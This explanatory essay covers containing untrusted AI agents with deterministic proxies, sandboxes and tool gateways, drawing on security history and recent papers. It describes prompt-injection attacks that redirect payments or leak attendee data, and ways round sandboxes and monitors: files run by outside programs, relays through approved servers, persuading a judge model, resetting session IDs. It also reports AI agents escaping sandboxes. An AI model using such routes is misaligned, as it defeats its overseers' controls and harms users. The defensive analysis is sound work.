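# Mediating Proxies: Containing Capable but Untrusted AI Components

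## What a mediating proxy is and what it assumes

A mediating proxy is ordinary deterministic software that sits between an AI model and everything the model could affect, such as files, email, bank accounts and other computers. The model proposes an action, and the proxy checks it against a policy, which is a set of written rules. If the rules permit the action, the proxy carries it out; otherwise it blocks the action. The approach comes from computer security and aims to get useful work out of a capable model without first establishing that the model is trustworthy. Some proxies are sandboxes, isolated environments that block all of a program's routes to the outside except those the operators deliberately leave open. Others are tool gateways, which check requests one at a time.

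### Agents and the text they read

A language model only produces text, so developers make it act by running it in a loop. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes the simplest version. The developer instructs the model to write a line in a fixed format whenever it needs to do something, such as search the user's email. Ordinary code scans the model's output for that format, runs the search and adds the results to the next prompt. The model then requests another action or gives its final answer. The structured request is a tool call, and a model running in such a loop is an agent. A proxy can be placed between the request and its effect because ordinary code always runs there.

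The same loop also feeds the model text that strangers wrote. *Trident* (2026), which proposes a containment architecture of that name, gives an example in which Jane, a manager, forwards the user a caterer's email about a team offsite, with an invoice and some pending requests. The user tells the assistant to do what the email asks, pay from the team account and let Jane know when it is done. But an attacker has planted a line in the email saying that the caterer's bank details have changed and asking for payment to a new account. An undefended agent treats that line as if the user had written it and wires the money to the attacker, and nobody can reverse the transfer. A second planted line asks for the attendee list, including dietary and access needs, to be sent to an outside address, and the agent sends it.

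This is prompt injection, in which text in the data a model reads makes it act on someone else's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why it is so hard to remove. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it because a database engine can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, since it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C calls these models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem. Developers should therefore plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, and put deterministic limits on what the system can do.

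### Why training and detectors are not enough

Developers defend the model by training it to rank the user's instructions above anything in the data, and by adding detectors, usually smaller models, to spot injected text. These defences help a good deal. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), most known attempts to make ChatGPT leak secrets from a conversation fail because its safety training leads it to refuse. Detectors do worse, because mature attacks look more like social engineering than obvious commands, and spotting them is about as hard as spotting a lie. One attack email that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked half the time in testing. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'".

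The measured performance of such defences depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes an automated search that used each detector's confidence score to revise the attack text. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% against a fourth.

Models have improved since. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that fixed attack texts had stopped working on frontier models by mid-2025, and that attacks reused from a public human competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The team, at Google DeepMind, then built a stronger attacker from sixteen agents that share notes and get up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. The attacker succeeds in a scenario if the target model makes a specific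 tool call unrelated to the user's task. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven models tested, resisted the attacker in 87 scenarios through the first 150 tries and in 66 through all 320. Three open-weight models each resisted it in one scenario. When weaker Gemini models ran the attacks, Argon had resisted all or nearly all of them.

These figures don't measure how often a deployed product would do harm, because the team switched off Google's defences outside the model and the target actions were mostly harmless, which gives a model less reason to refuse them. They do show that a near-zero score against last year's attacker does little to predict the score against next year's. Small rates also add up over many attempts. If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, an attacker who makes a thousand attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

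A check outside the model can withstand attacks that defeat the model's own defences. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an adaptive attacker in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a filter in application code that inspected each reply before delivery, and it had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, the filter only had to keep embedded secrets out of replies, and most of what an agent does is harder to write a rule for.

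### Two reasons for distrust

In the caterer case, the email deceives a model that has no harmful goal of its own. A model could also pursue an unwanted goal without being deceived, which researchers call misalignment. *Tether* (2026), which presents a monitor for agents that work through a computer's command line, names both causes: agents can leak data or run malicious programs "due to misalignment or due to a prompt injection". The two causes call for different assumptions.

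Researchers largely agree on how to model an adversary who tries to deceive the agent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attacker who writes at least one source the agent reads, knows the whole design and adapts to it, but controls neither the model's weights nor the enforcement layer. The user's own request counts as trustworthy.

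A misaligned model is an adversary inside the system. It needs no planted text, has access to the user's private instructions, and could behave well until an opportunity arises. There is less evidence that current models pose this danger, and developers rate it low. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

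A design can protect against deception without protecting against misalignment. For example, keeping the planning model away from untrusted text protects it from the caterer's email but does nothing about a planner with bad aims. *Trident* contains one guarantee that covers only deception and one that also covers misalignment. Its bounded-influence theorem limits how many different courses of action an attacker can select by changing the text, so it applies only to attacks made through text. Its authority-confinement theorem states that every executed call passes a root policy that an administrator wrote in advance, and this holds for any planner.

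*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) considers stronger attackers than most papers do. They range from a naive attacker to a fully compromised model that obeys every injected instruction, tries every variant of every attack in a library, and floods the user with approval requests. Even the compromised model is not quite a misaligned one, because it works through someone else's list of attacks and so is more predictable than a model that devises its own.

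### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

Computer security met the problem of the untrusted insider half a century ago, with human users. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, although any of them might write hostile programs for it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, a checker that compares every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs with a list of what its user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

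- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing.

Anderson's counterexample was GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware checked that each user's program stayed within its own area of memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf, for instance to read or write to a device. So the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor either. At 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was far too large to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times, which showed that it could not protect itself.

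*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives design principles that explain these requirements. Complete mediation means checking every access for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple so that the code can be inspected line by line, which is necessary because ordinary use never exercises improper access paths and so doesn't reveal these flaws. Fail-safe defaults means refusing whatever the rules do not expressly permit. This is safer because a mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate and someone soon complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, possibly unnoticed.

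The caterer case shows the value of that last principle. *Trident*'s policy for this case permits one payment of at most $5,000, to an account taken from the company's own record of approved vendors. The account number in the email does not come from that record, so the monitor refuses the payment. It can do this without a list of fraudulent accounts and without determining whether the email is genuine.

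Papers on present-day proxies claim Anderson's properties directly. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes ARM, a proxy between a model and the server that runs its tools. According to the paper, every tool call passes through ARM's evaluation function, and ARM runs in a separate process that the agent cannot modify. Its four layers of checks follow fixed rules, and a denial from any layer is final. The claim that every call passes through ARM holds only under the paper's stated deployment model, in which the agent has no other path to the tools, and whoever installs the proxy must ensure this.

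The trusted computing base is the set of all parts whose failure would break the security guarantee. A good way to find it, given in *AgentKernel* (2026), is to ask which components we must trust to constrain an agent that may behave adversarially. The agent and its language model are then outside the base by design. *Trident* trusts none of its three language models, and lists the monitor, the interface for user approvals and the root policy as its trusted base. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* also lists the tools' code. Trident leaves the tools out but assumes that they follow their specification and accurately report facts such as who sent an email. A tool that misreported the sender could break the guarantee, so by the definition above the tools belong in Trident's base too.

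### The containment argument

The case for a mediating proxy comes down to four premises.

1. Coverage: every effect of the model passes through the proxy.
2. Correctness: the proxy enforces its policy, and nothing the model does can alter the proxy or the policy.
3. True inputs: the facts on which the proxy decides are true.
4. Adequacy: everything the policy permits on true facts is acceptable, singly and in combination.

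Therefore no unacceptable effect occurs, whatever the model does.

The argument is valid. In any run of the agent, every effect went through the proxy, by coverage. The policy permitted each effect, given the facts the proxy had and the effects it had already allowed, by correctness. Those facts were true, by the third premise. The policy therefore permits the whole sequence of effects on true facts, and adequacy makes any such sequence acceptable, both item by item and as a whole. No step depends on how the model chose its proposals, so the conclusion holds even if the model is deceived or misaligned.

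Anyone who doubts the conclusion must therefore doubt at least one premise. The chance of an unacceptable effect is also at most the sum of the chances that each premise fails.

All four can fail in the caterer case. Coverage fails if the assistant also has a browser that is logged in to the bank, because transfers made there bypass the payment rule. "Effect" has to be read broadly because a misleading summary can lead the user to do the damage by hand, and *Trident* does not stop attacks that involve no tool call. Correctness fails if the code that compares account numbers has a bug. The third premise fails if someone has already changed the account in the vendor record, because the proxy will then approve a payment to a thief.

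Adequacy is the hardest to secure because it concerns what people want as well as what software does. There is no trusted record of how much the caterer is owed, so Trident's policy has to accept the amount in the email, up to the cap. An inflated invoice for $4,900 would pass. The words "in combination" are there because several payments can each stay within a cap but together exceed it, and a proxy that checks one call at a time will miss this. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that designers who focus only on the mechanism, especially an unbeatable one, can end up with "false confidence" in everything around it. Their warning applies to a flawless monitor that enforces a careless policy.

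### How AgentDojo scores a defence

A proxy that refused everything would trivially satisfy the fourth premise but be useless, so tests have to measure lost work as well as prevented harm. The usual benchmark is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Its first version has 97 user tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking environments, and combines them with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. Ordinary code inspects the environment after each run, for example to see whether money has moved to the attacker's account. The team avoided a language model as judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

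The benchmark reports three numbers. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without any adversarial side effect. The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

In *Trident*'s tests on a later version, with 909 attacked runs, an undefended agent using GPT-4.1 had an attack success rate of 34.1%. With Trident's monitor, the rate was 0.1%, even when every approval request was granted. Utility under attack rose from 56.9% to 64.0%, but the protection reduced benign utility from 82.5% to 68.0%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, the undefended agent resisted all 909 attacks, so a zero on AgentDojo may be due to the model's training and not be evidence that the proxy works. Anderson had made the more general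 point that when a team tests a computer by trying to break in and fails, the system's security remains unknown.

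## Complete mediation: closing every other route

The coverage premise requires every effect of the model to pass through the proxy. Meeting it takes both isolation, which uses a sandbox to remove routes, and mediation, which controls what may pass along the routes that remain. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) calls the two properties confinement and authorization, and a system can have one without the other.

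A tool gateway on an ordinary laptop mediates the agent's tool calls but does not isolate the agent. A script that the agent starts can open its own network connection, bypassing the gateway. An agent in a sealed virtual machine with an open internet connection is isolated, but nothing mediates its traffic. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026), written for Vercel, a cloud company that sells sandboxes, says that this kind of isolation "contains the process, not its consequences". A program inside can upload everything it can read without escaping the virtual machine. Cutting the connection would stop that, but then the agent could not download a code library, query a database or deliver its result. A useful system therefore needs an isolated environment with few routes out and a check on each.

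### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a computer could stop a program written by someone else from passing on a customer's private data. Besides the obvious leaks through files and messages, the program could encode data in the bill for its service, because the program's owner receives a copy. It could also vary its load on the machine so that another program could recover the data from the changes in speed. Routes like this last one, which nobody built to carry information, are called covert channels.

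Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. Few useful programs can work that way, so Lampson added a rule that any program a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined as well.

In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, Rushby (1981) proposed building secure systems on a separation kernel, a small operating-system core that divides one computer into compartments. The compartments behave like separate machines joined only by known communication lines. To verify the kernel, one proves that the compartments could not influence each other if those lines were cut.

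The separation kernel does not restrict what crosses a line, so Rushby gave that job to a separate component. In one example, a device encrypts a computer's network traffic. The address on each message must be readable by the network, so addresses take a bypass around the encryption unit, and untrusted software could use that bypass to send out secrets. Rushby put a small checker, called a censor, on the bypass to refuse anything that did not fit a rigid format. In an agent system, the sandbox corresponds to the separation kernel and the mediating proxy to the censor.

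Sandboxes today use different barriers to separate the agent's code from the host, the machine they run on. Containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. Some products insert a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program. Others use a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compared five products and found clear architectural differences between these three classes, but not between products of the same class. MicroVMs can fail too. In August 2026 Vercel offered a $1 million pool of rewards for finding ways through its microVMs or the network controls around them. By early October its chief executive had confirmed a flaw in the Linux software beneath the microVMs, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026).

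### Four places to check an action

The operator must also choose where to put the check. Suppose an agent working on a company's code sends the file customers.csv to a server outside the company. The check could examine this action at any of four levels, and different information is available at each.

The tool call is the most informative place to check. If the agent uses a tool made for sending files, the request names the file and the recipient, and a rule can be as specific as "customer files may go only to addresses in the company directory". But the check covers only what the agent declares. Coding agents usually have a tool that runs any command, and if the agent uses it to start a script, the request may contain little more than the script's name. A tool can also do more than its description promises. Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, tested a tool whose call and output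 both looked normal. It checked a proposed code change, as advertised, but also deleted a system file holding password data.

A web proxy checks each outgoing request to a website or online service, whichever program made it, including requests that result from an agent's clicks in a browser. For the upload, it can check the destination, the type of request and, if it can decrypt them, the contents. To decrypt, the proxy has to stand in for the destination server, and programs in the sandbox must accept its certificate in place of the server's. Without decryption, it can check much less. According to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* documentation, the company's network filter normally reads only the name of an approved site. A web proxy also misses any damage that involves no web request, such as deleting customers.csv.

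Programs need the kernel's help to open files or connections, and each request they make to it is a system call. A check at this level covers the hidden script and the deletion as well as the upload. The upload appears as one call that opens customers.csv for reading and another that connects to a numerical internet address. Joos and Pradel point out that the traffic that follows is usually encrypted, so stealing data and installing a software package look alike. System calls are also numerous, and in their tests one coding task without an attack produced about 28,000 decisions.

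The check can also sit at the edge of a virtual machine, where data passes between the machine and its host. Whatever happens inside the machine, the upload crosses this edge as a read from a shared folder followed by an outgoing network request. The check does not depend on the kernel inside the machine, but it receives no tool name, arguments or record of which program acted. If the agent transforms the data between the read and the request, the host may be unable to match the two.

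Hempel and colleagues call this loss of meaning a semantic gap. A policy at the host boundary can refer only to paths, destinations and the values an action carries, so it cannot express some rules about tools. Operators can reduce the problem by combining levels. If a sandbox leaves the agent no route out except a tool gateway, the gateway covers every deliberate route, and its rules can still refer to named actions. This works when the operator can name the necessary actions in advance, which is often impossible for open-ended coding work. Two systems from autumn 2026 try to check such work at a lower level.

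### Kairos: holding effects at the host boundary

Kairos, which Hempel and colleagues published in October 2026, runs an unmodified agent in a microVM. Three channels lead out of the microVM: a shared working folder, the network, and the terminal where the user gives the task and receives the answer. Kairos decrypts web traffic on the host, so it checks whole requests at the boundary.

A conventional monitor must allow or refuse an action as soon as the agent proposes it. Kairos can also defer the decision until the action would become irreversible, and let the agent carry on in the meantime. A fixed policy sorts the actions:

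- If one of the operator's rules forbids the action, Kairos refuses it.
- If the values that steer the action, such as a recipient or a command, come from trusted sources, and the policy clears the data for that destination, Kairos releases it.
- Kairos defers everything else to a separate judge, which by default is a language model without tools.

Kairos stores deferred file changes in a copy that only the agent can see. It keeps deferred network requests at the boundary and gives the agent a placeholder reply. If the agent needs the real reply, as when it fetches a web page, the judge has to decide before Kairos sends the request. The judge can release only what the policy deferred, so it cannot override the policy's refusals.

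Hempel and colleagues give the example of an agent that follows an online guide to set up a code project. An attacker wrote part of the guide, including an instruction to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many legitimate guides include the same step, so refusing it would break legitimate work. Kairos holds the script in the agent's private copy. When the agent next saves a version, the script runs inside the microVM and tries to send out the user's private key. The policy blocks that request, and the judge discards the script based on this evidence.

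Even if the agent is misaligned, the design guarantees that every effect leaving the microVM passes the monitor, that none becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that a refused effect never becomes visible outside. These guarantees assume that the three channels are the only ones and that the host and monitor work correctly, which are again the coverage and correctness premises. They also assume that the company providing the model does not help the attacker, because Kairos logs the traffic to that company but always releases it. Hempel and colleagues leave out escapes from the microVM, covert channels, and harm caused by the agent's answer itself.

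On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. Benign utility was 85.1%, compared with 82.7% without a defence. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, Kairos reduced attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 55.5% to 37.1%, because later steps sometimes depended on actions that Kairos was holding. An attacker that rewrote its text over six rounds succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The remaining successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to act on a document, and the judge treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

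These results measure how well Kairos decides what to release, not its coverage. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so there was no machine boundary to guard, and the team passed the tool calls to Kairos through an adapter. The team tested the actual boundary only for speed, and found that it added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each web request.

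The policy alone released 83% of the actions in AgentDojo runs without an attack. When the team removed the judge and had Kairos refuse everything the policy deferred, attack success did not change measurably, but benign utility fell to 42.7%. On this benchmark, the fixed rules were enough for security, and the judge model let more legitimate work through.

### AgentBouncer: fixed rules backed by a model

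AgentBouncer, which Joos and Pradel published in November 2026, checks system calls. The Linux kernel pauses each call that concerns files, running programs or the network, and carries it out only if AgentBouncer approves. Because a network call reveals little, a fixed rule blocks every outside connection except those through a web proxy. The proxy decrypts web requests and submits them to the same checks as the system calls.

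A list of 60 fixed rules approves routine actions, such as running standard system programs. A cache reuses decisions from earlier in the same run. Any other action goes to a language model, which receives the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for it. The model judges whether the action is necessary and whether it is safe. It can also approve a whole folder at once, and the cache then allows similar actions throughout that folder.

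To test this, Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with four delivery methods, for 340 attacks. Each attack used an instruction planted in the task description, a deceptive tool, a malicious script already on the machine, or tampered code in the project, while the agent worked on real software issues. The comparison included AgentSpec, which checks tool calls against fixed rules, and Drift and LlamaGuard-Tool, which check them with language models. It also included AgentSentinel, which monitors system events and kills the responsible program after a harmful event.

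| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved, no attack | Harmless tool calls that failed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% | – |
| AgentSpec | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| Drift | 83.5% | 67.1% | 1.0% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | 11.5% | 1.2% | 71.6% |
| AgentSentinel | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.3% |
| AgentBouncer without its model | 0.0% | 8.2% | 13.9% |

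Much of the difference between the defences comes from where each one checks. Every attack through a dishonest tool succeeded against Drift, while 7% succeeded against AgentBouncer. LlamaGuard-Tool had a low attack success rate only because it refused most of the agent's work. AgentSentinel often acted too late, and in 24 attacks it killed the program after the full damage had occurred. AgentBouncer's checks raised the average length of a task from 60 to 108 seconds.

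In one group of attacks, similar to the customers.csv example, a script tried to read a system configuration file and post it to an unrelated server. The model allowed the read under three of the four delivery methods, since reading the file does no harm by itself. It refused the upload every time, because the web proxy had given it the destination and the contents. Most of the 36 successful attacks were partial steps that did not look clearly harmful, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Two succeeded because a cached approval was too broad.

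AgentBouncer as a whole is not deterministic. In runs without an attack, the fixed rules settled 96.69% of decisions, cached decisions settled 3.28%, and new calls to the model settled 0.03%, or about eight per task. But the 60 rules can only approve, so apart from the rule against direct connections, every refusal in the tests came from the model or its cached decisions. Kairos similarly depended on its judge, because the team tested it without any rules that forbid an action.

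Both systems intercept actions deterministically, so the coverage premise does not depend on a model's judgement. A model still judges which actions to allow, so the conclusion of the containment argument no longer holds "whatever the model does". An agent could persuade the judge. AgentBouncer's judge reads a reason the agent wrote, and in the main tests GPT-5.6 Luna served as both agent and judge. Joos and Pradel assume that the agent may be mistaken or manipulated but is not malicious. Text from an outsider can also reach the judge. The two delivery methods that planted text in the task succeeded 14.1% of the time, mostly with attacks that were not clearly harmful, compared with 7.1% for the other two.

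The version without a model, in the last row of the table, is deterministic and refuses whatever the 60 rules do not allow. No attack succeeded against it. This is some evidence that system-call checks covered the routes these attacks used, although the agent may have stopped before it reached some of them. Under this version, the agent could no longer write to the project's files and solved only 8.2% of its tasks. For work that follows a known pattern, an operator could add rules and do without the model. But a list broad enough for every coding task would allow some actions that are necessary in one task and harmful in another.

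### Files that outside programs trust

Even a complete check on the agent's own actions can miss what other programs later do with its files. In July 2026 Pillar Security published seven findings about four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that in almost every case the agent wrote a file where the rules allowed it to, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran the file or followed settings in it. The agent did not have to break the sandbox directly. Software development depends on programs using files this way, since project files tell a developer's tools how to build and test the code.

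Some findings involved other weaknesses. One sandbox allowed everything except a list of forbidden operations, and the list was incomplete. Another product approved commands by name without checking what their options made them do. In a third case, agents could reach a background service that had more access to the host than they did.

In the cases involving files, the sandbox permitted the write, but nothing checked what the outside program did later. This breaks Lampson's rule about calls, because the outside program was not confined and could not be trusted with input from the agent. Cohen and colleagues recommend running such programs under the agent's own policy where possible, and asking for approval when an agent changes files that can trigger execution.

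Monitors like Kairos reduce this risk but do not remove it. Kairos can hold a file while the agent tries it inside the microVM, but once the file is released, a program on the host may use it in a way the trial did not reveal. Joos and Pradel acknowledge a similar limit for code that runs only after the agent has finished.

The makers fixed five of the seven flaws, and OpenAI paid a reward for the report of a severe one in Codex. Google accepted the two Antigravity findings as valid but lowered their severity rating, saying they were difficult to exploit. It did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. An attack would require a developer to trust a malicious project, which The Next Web calls an everyday risk of using such agents.

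### Approved servers that pass data on

A network filter can have the same weakness when a server on its approved list acts on what the agent sends. In October 2026 the security company AIR disclosed such a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, involving the way servers handle digital certificates. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that a program in the sandbox could make an approved server contact an unapproved one and pass data to it. The sandbox never communicated with the unapproved server, so its filter detected nothing wrong.

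AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, but could not rule it out. Vercel did not immediately answer Smalley's request for comment. According to AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman, Vercel said it needed time because it was not yet clear how to patch the flaw.

Vercel's documentation already described a related limit. Several sites can share the same servers, so a filter that checks only the name of an approved site cannot always identify which site receives a request. Vercel advises customers to approve narrow, single-purpose sites, or to have the filter decrypt requests and control them in more detail. Tuttle had listed other ways for data to escape an intact microVM. A sandbox with no other connection may still be able to look up internet names, and a filter may allow contact with any site if its list of approved sites is empty. An attacker may also turn a trusted package service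 into a relay. That risk drew attention after OpenAI models escaped a sandbox in July 2026. Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026) describes the incident.

Lampson's rule applies to approved servers as well as to programs on the same machine. If a server can forward what it receives, its failure can break the guarantee, so it belongs in the trusted computing base, which grows with each destination an operator approves. Vercel also offers a setting that blocks all outbound traffic, including name lookups, for work that doesn't need a connection.

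## Tool gateways: which calls a policy can stop

When a tool gateway is an agent's only way out of a sandbox, the gateway's rules determine everything the agent can do outside the sandbox. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells such a gateway as part of its Bedrock AgentCore service. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the gateway intercepts every call an agent makes through it and checks the call outside the agent's code.

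### One call through the gateway

Suppose an agent that manages a team's bank account asks to transfer $4,000 to a caterer. A gateway with a full set of checks handles the request in five steps:

1. It parses the request into a tool name and named values, here the two accounts and the amount.
2. It identifies the tool and the caller, and checks them against an allowlist, which names the tools that this caller may use.
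3. It checks the arguments, for example whether the amount is under a cap.
4. It checks the history, for example how much the agent has already paid out.
5. It allows the call, refuses it or asks a person.

Parsing is easy when a tool takes a few typed values and hard when it takes free text. A shell command can delete the same file in many ways, such as with a short file name, a relative path or a small Python program, so a rule that searches the text for forbidden words will miss some of them. A request that gives the operation and the full path in separate fields avoids this problem.

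An argument constraint narrows a permission that the allowlist grants. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, an introduction to the company's rule language, gives the example of a refund tool that only a user named John may use, for refunds of $500 or less. The rule printed below that requirement allows only amounts less than 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The mistake is harmless, but it shows that a gateway can correctly enforce a rule that differs slightly from what its author meant.

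A gateway needs a fixed way to resolve conflicts between rules. In Cedar, a call goes ahead only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. The research gateway Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) works the same way. It applies prohibitions first and blocks any call that matches no rule. By default, it returns an error message explaining why it blocked the call, so the agent can try something else.

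Asking a person for approval suits calls that are only sometimes acceptable. In a product from Databricks, a data and AI company, a session's risk score rises as the agent handles sensitive material. An email that would have been sent automatically early in the session may need the user's approval later.

### Why the gateway needs a memory

Suppose a policy caps each payment at $5,000 and the agent makes three payments of $4,000. A gateway that keeps no record of earlier payments checks each one separately and allows all three, so $12,000 leaves the account.

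If the gateway instead applies the cap to a running total, it allows the first $4,000 payment. It refuses the second and third, because either would raise the total from $4,000 to $8,000.

Cedar has no such memory. As InfoQ (2026) explains, it gives the same answer to the same request whatever happened before, so its rules are easier to audit but cannot describe a sequence of calls. AWS therefore added support for Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier calls in a session. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that forbids a transfer if it would bring the five-minute total to 3,000 or more. With transfers of 1,000 each, the first two pass and the third fails. Other rules make an approval valid for only one transfer, or block transfers for three minutes after the gateway has denied a balance lookup.

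According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule enforcing these limits can look back at most 24 hours and only within one session. The calling program also chooses the session's ID, so it can reset the total by starting a new session. AWS warns customers not to treat such a limit as a security control against a determined caller. That warning applies to a misaligned agent if the agent can choose the ID.

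The history must also be complete. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) found that a gateway's log lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. A total computed from such a log would be too low. Jing stopped the losses by adding a lock that made the programs take turns.

### The confused deputy

A call can pass every check on the tool and the caller and still misuse the caller's authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler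 had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

No component malfunctioned. The compiler acted for both the company and the user, and held permissions from both. When it tried to open the file, the operating system could not determine which party's permission it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies an object and grants permission to use it. A user who wants output in a file must then give the compiler a capability for that file, and an ordinary user has none for the billing records.

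An agent is the same kind of deputy. It has the user's permission to send email or move money, but the address or account number may come from a stranger's message. A gateway repeats the operating system's mistake if it checks only whether the agent may make payments, and not where the account number came from.

AWS's partial remedy is a rule that permits a transfer only to an account returned by an earlier lookup in the session. It stops the agent from paying an account number it invented or copied from an email. But the agent also chooses which customer to look up, so the rule cannot establish that the user wanted to pay that customer. Other designs track where each value came from.

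### What a monitor can enforce

Some rules are beyond any gateway of this type, however carefully someone writes them. In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider proved a limit on monitors that watch a single run of a program and stop it before it breaks a rule. *Science of Security Historical Perspective* puts the theorem in one line: such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. These are rules with two features:

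- Each run complies or fails on its own, without comparison with other runs.
- If a run breaks the rule, it does so at some definite point, and nothing that happens later can repair it.

"Only Alice can read this file" and "send no message after reading this file" are both safety properties. A spending cap is also a safety property, because it is violated at the moment the total passes the cap.

The policy "the caterer eventually gets paid" does not qualify. However long the agent has waited, it could still pay later, so the monitor can never detect a violation. Adding a deadline would make violations detectable, but a monitor that can only stop the agent still couldn't cause the payment. The theorem therefore rules out using such a monitor to guarantee that the agent will finish its work.

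Secrecy is unenforceable for a different reason. Suppose the attendee list must not influence what the agent sends out. One run shows a single list and the messages that followed, but the agent might have sent the same messages with another list. Establishing influence requires comparing runs. A monitor can enforce a stricter policy, such as a ban on all messages after the agent reads the list, but that also blocks harmless ones. A monitor also cannot enforce averages over many runs, such as a required mean running time.

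Basin and colleagues (2012) describe later work by Ligatti and others on stronger monitors, which can suppress an action or insert one and let the program continue. A gateway that returns an error message for a forbidden call is a monitor of this type. But it still monitors only a single run, so it cannot directly enforce a rule about differences between runs.

### Who writes the policy

Administrators usually write the policies. AWS made its policy feature generally available in March 2026, and *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026) describes it as a tool for security, compliance and operations teams. These teams can first run a rule in a mode that logs its decisions without enforcing them, so they can find mistaken refusals before the rule interrupts anyone's work. They can also describe a rule in English and have a model draft the formal version. Automated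 checks look for rules that are too broad, too narrow or impossible to satisfy.

Administrators write policies before they know the task, so their rules have to cover every task. *Trident* gives an example of a company-wide policy that permits payments to approved vendors and file sharing within the company. That policy would also let an injected instruction trigger a second payment or send the attendee list to every employee.

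The user knows the task but may not know which permissions it requires. Someone who asks an agent to deal with the caterer's email has not read it closely enough to list them in advance, because avoiding that work is the reason for using the agent. Approving every call would also take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Progent has a language model write a policy for each task, based on the user's request and the list of tools. The model writes this policy before it sees any outside text, so an attacker has had no chance to influence it. Shi and colleagues tested this initial policy on AgentDojo without any later changes, and it reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%.

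Many tasks need permissions that the request does not mention. In Progent's main example, the user asks the agent to do what Alice's to-do email says. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The email then asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack, and the agent cannot do this without new permissions. Progent updates the policy as follows:

1. A model decides whether the last tool call might require a change. It sees the call but not the result.
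2. If so, a model reads the result and drafts a new policy.
3. A solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, checks whether the new policy permits any call that the old one did not.
4. If it permits none, the update takes effect automatically. Otherwise, the update needs approval.

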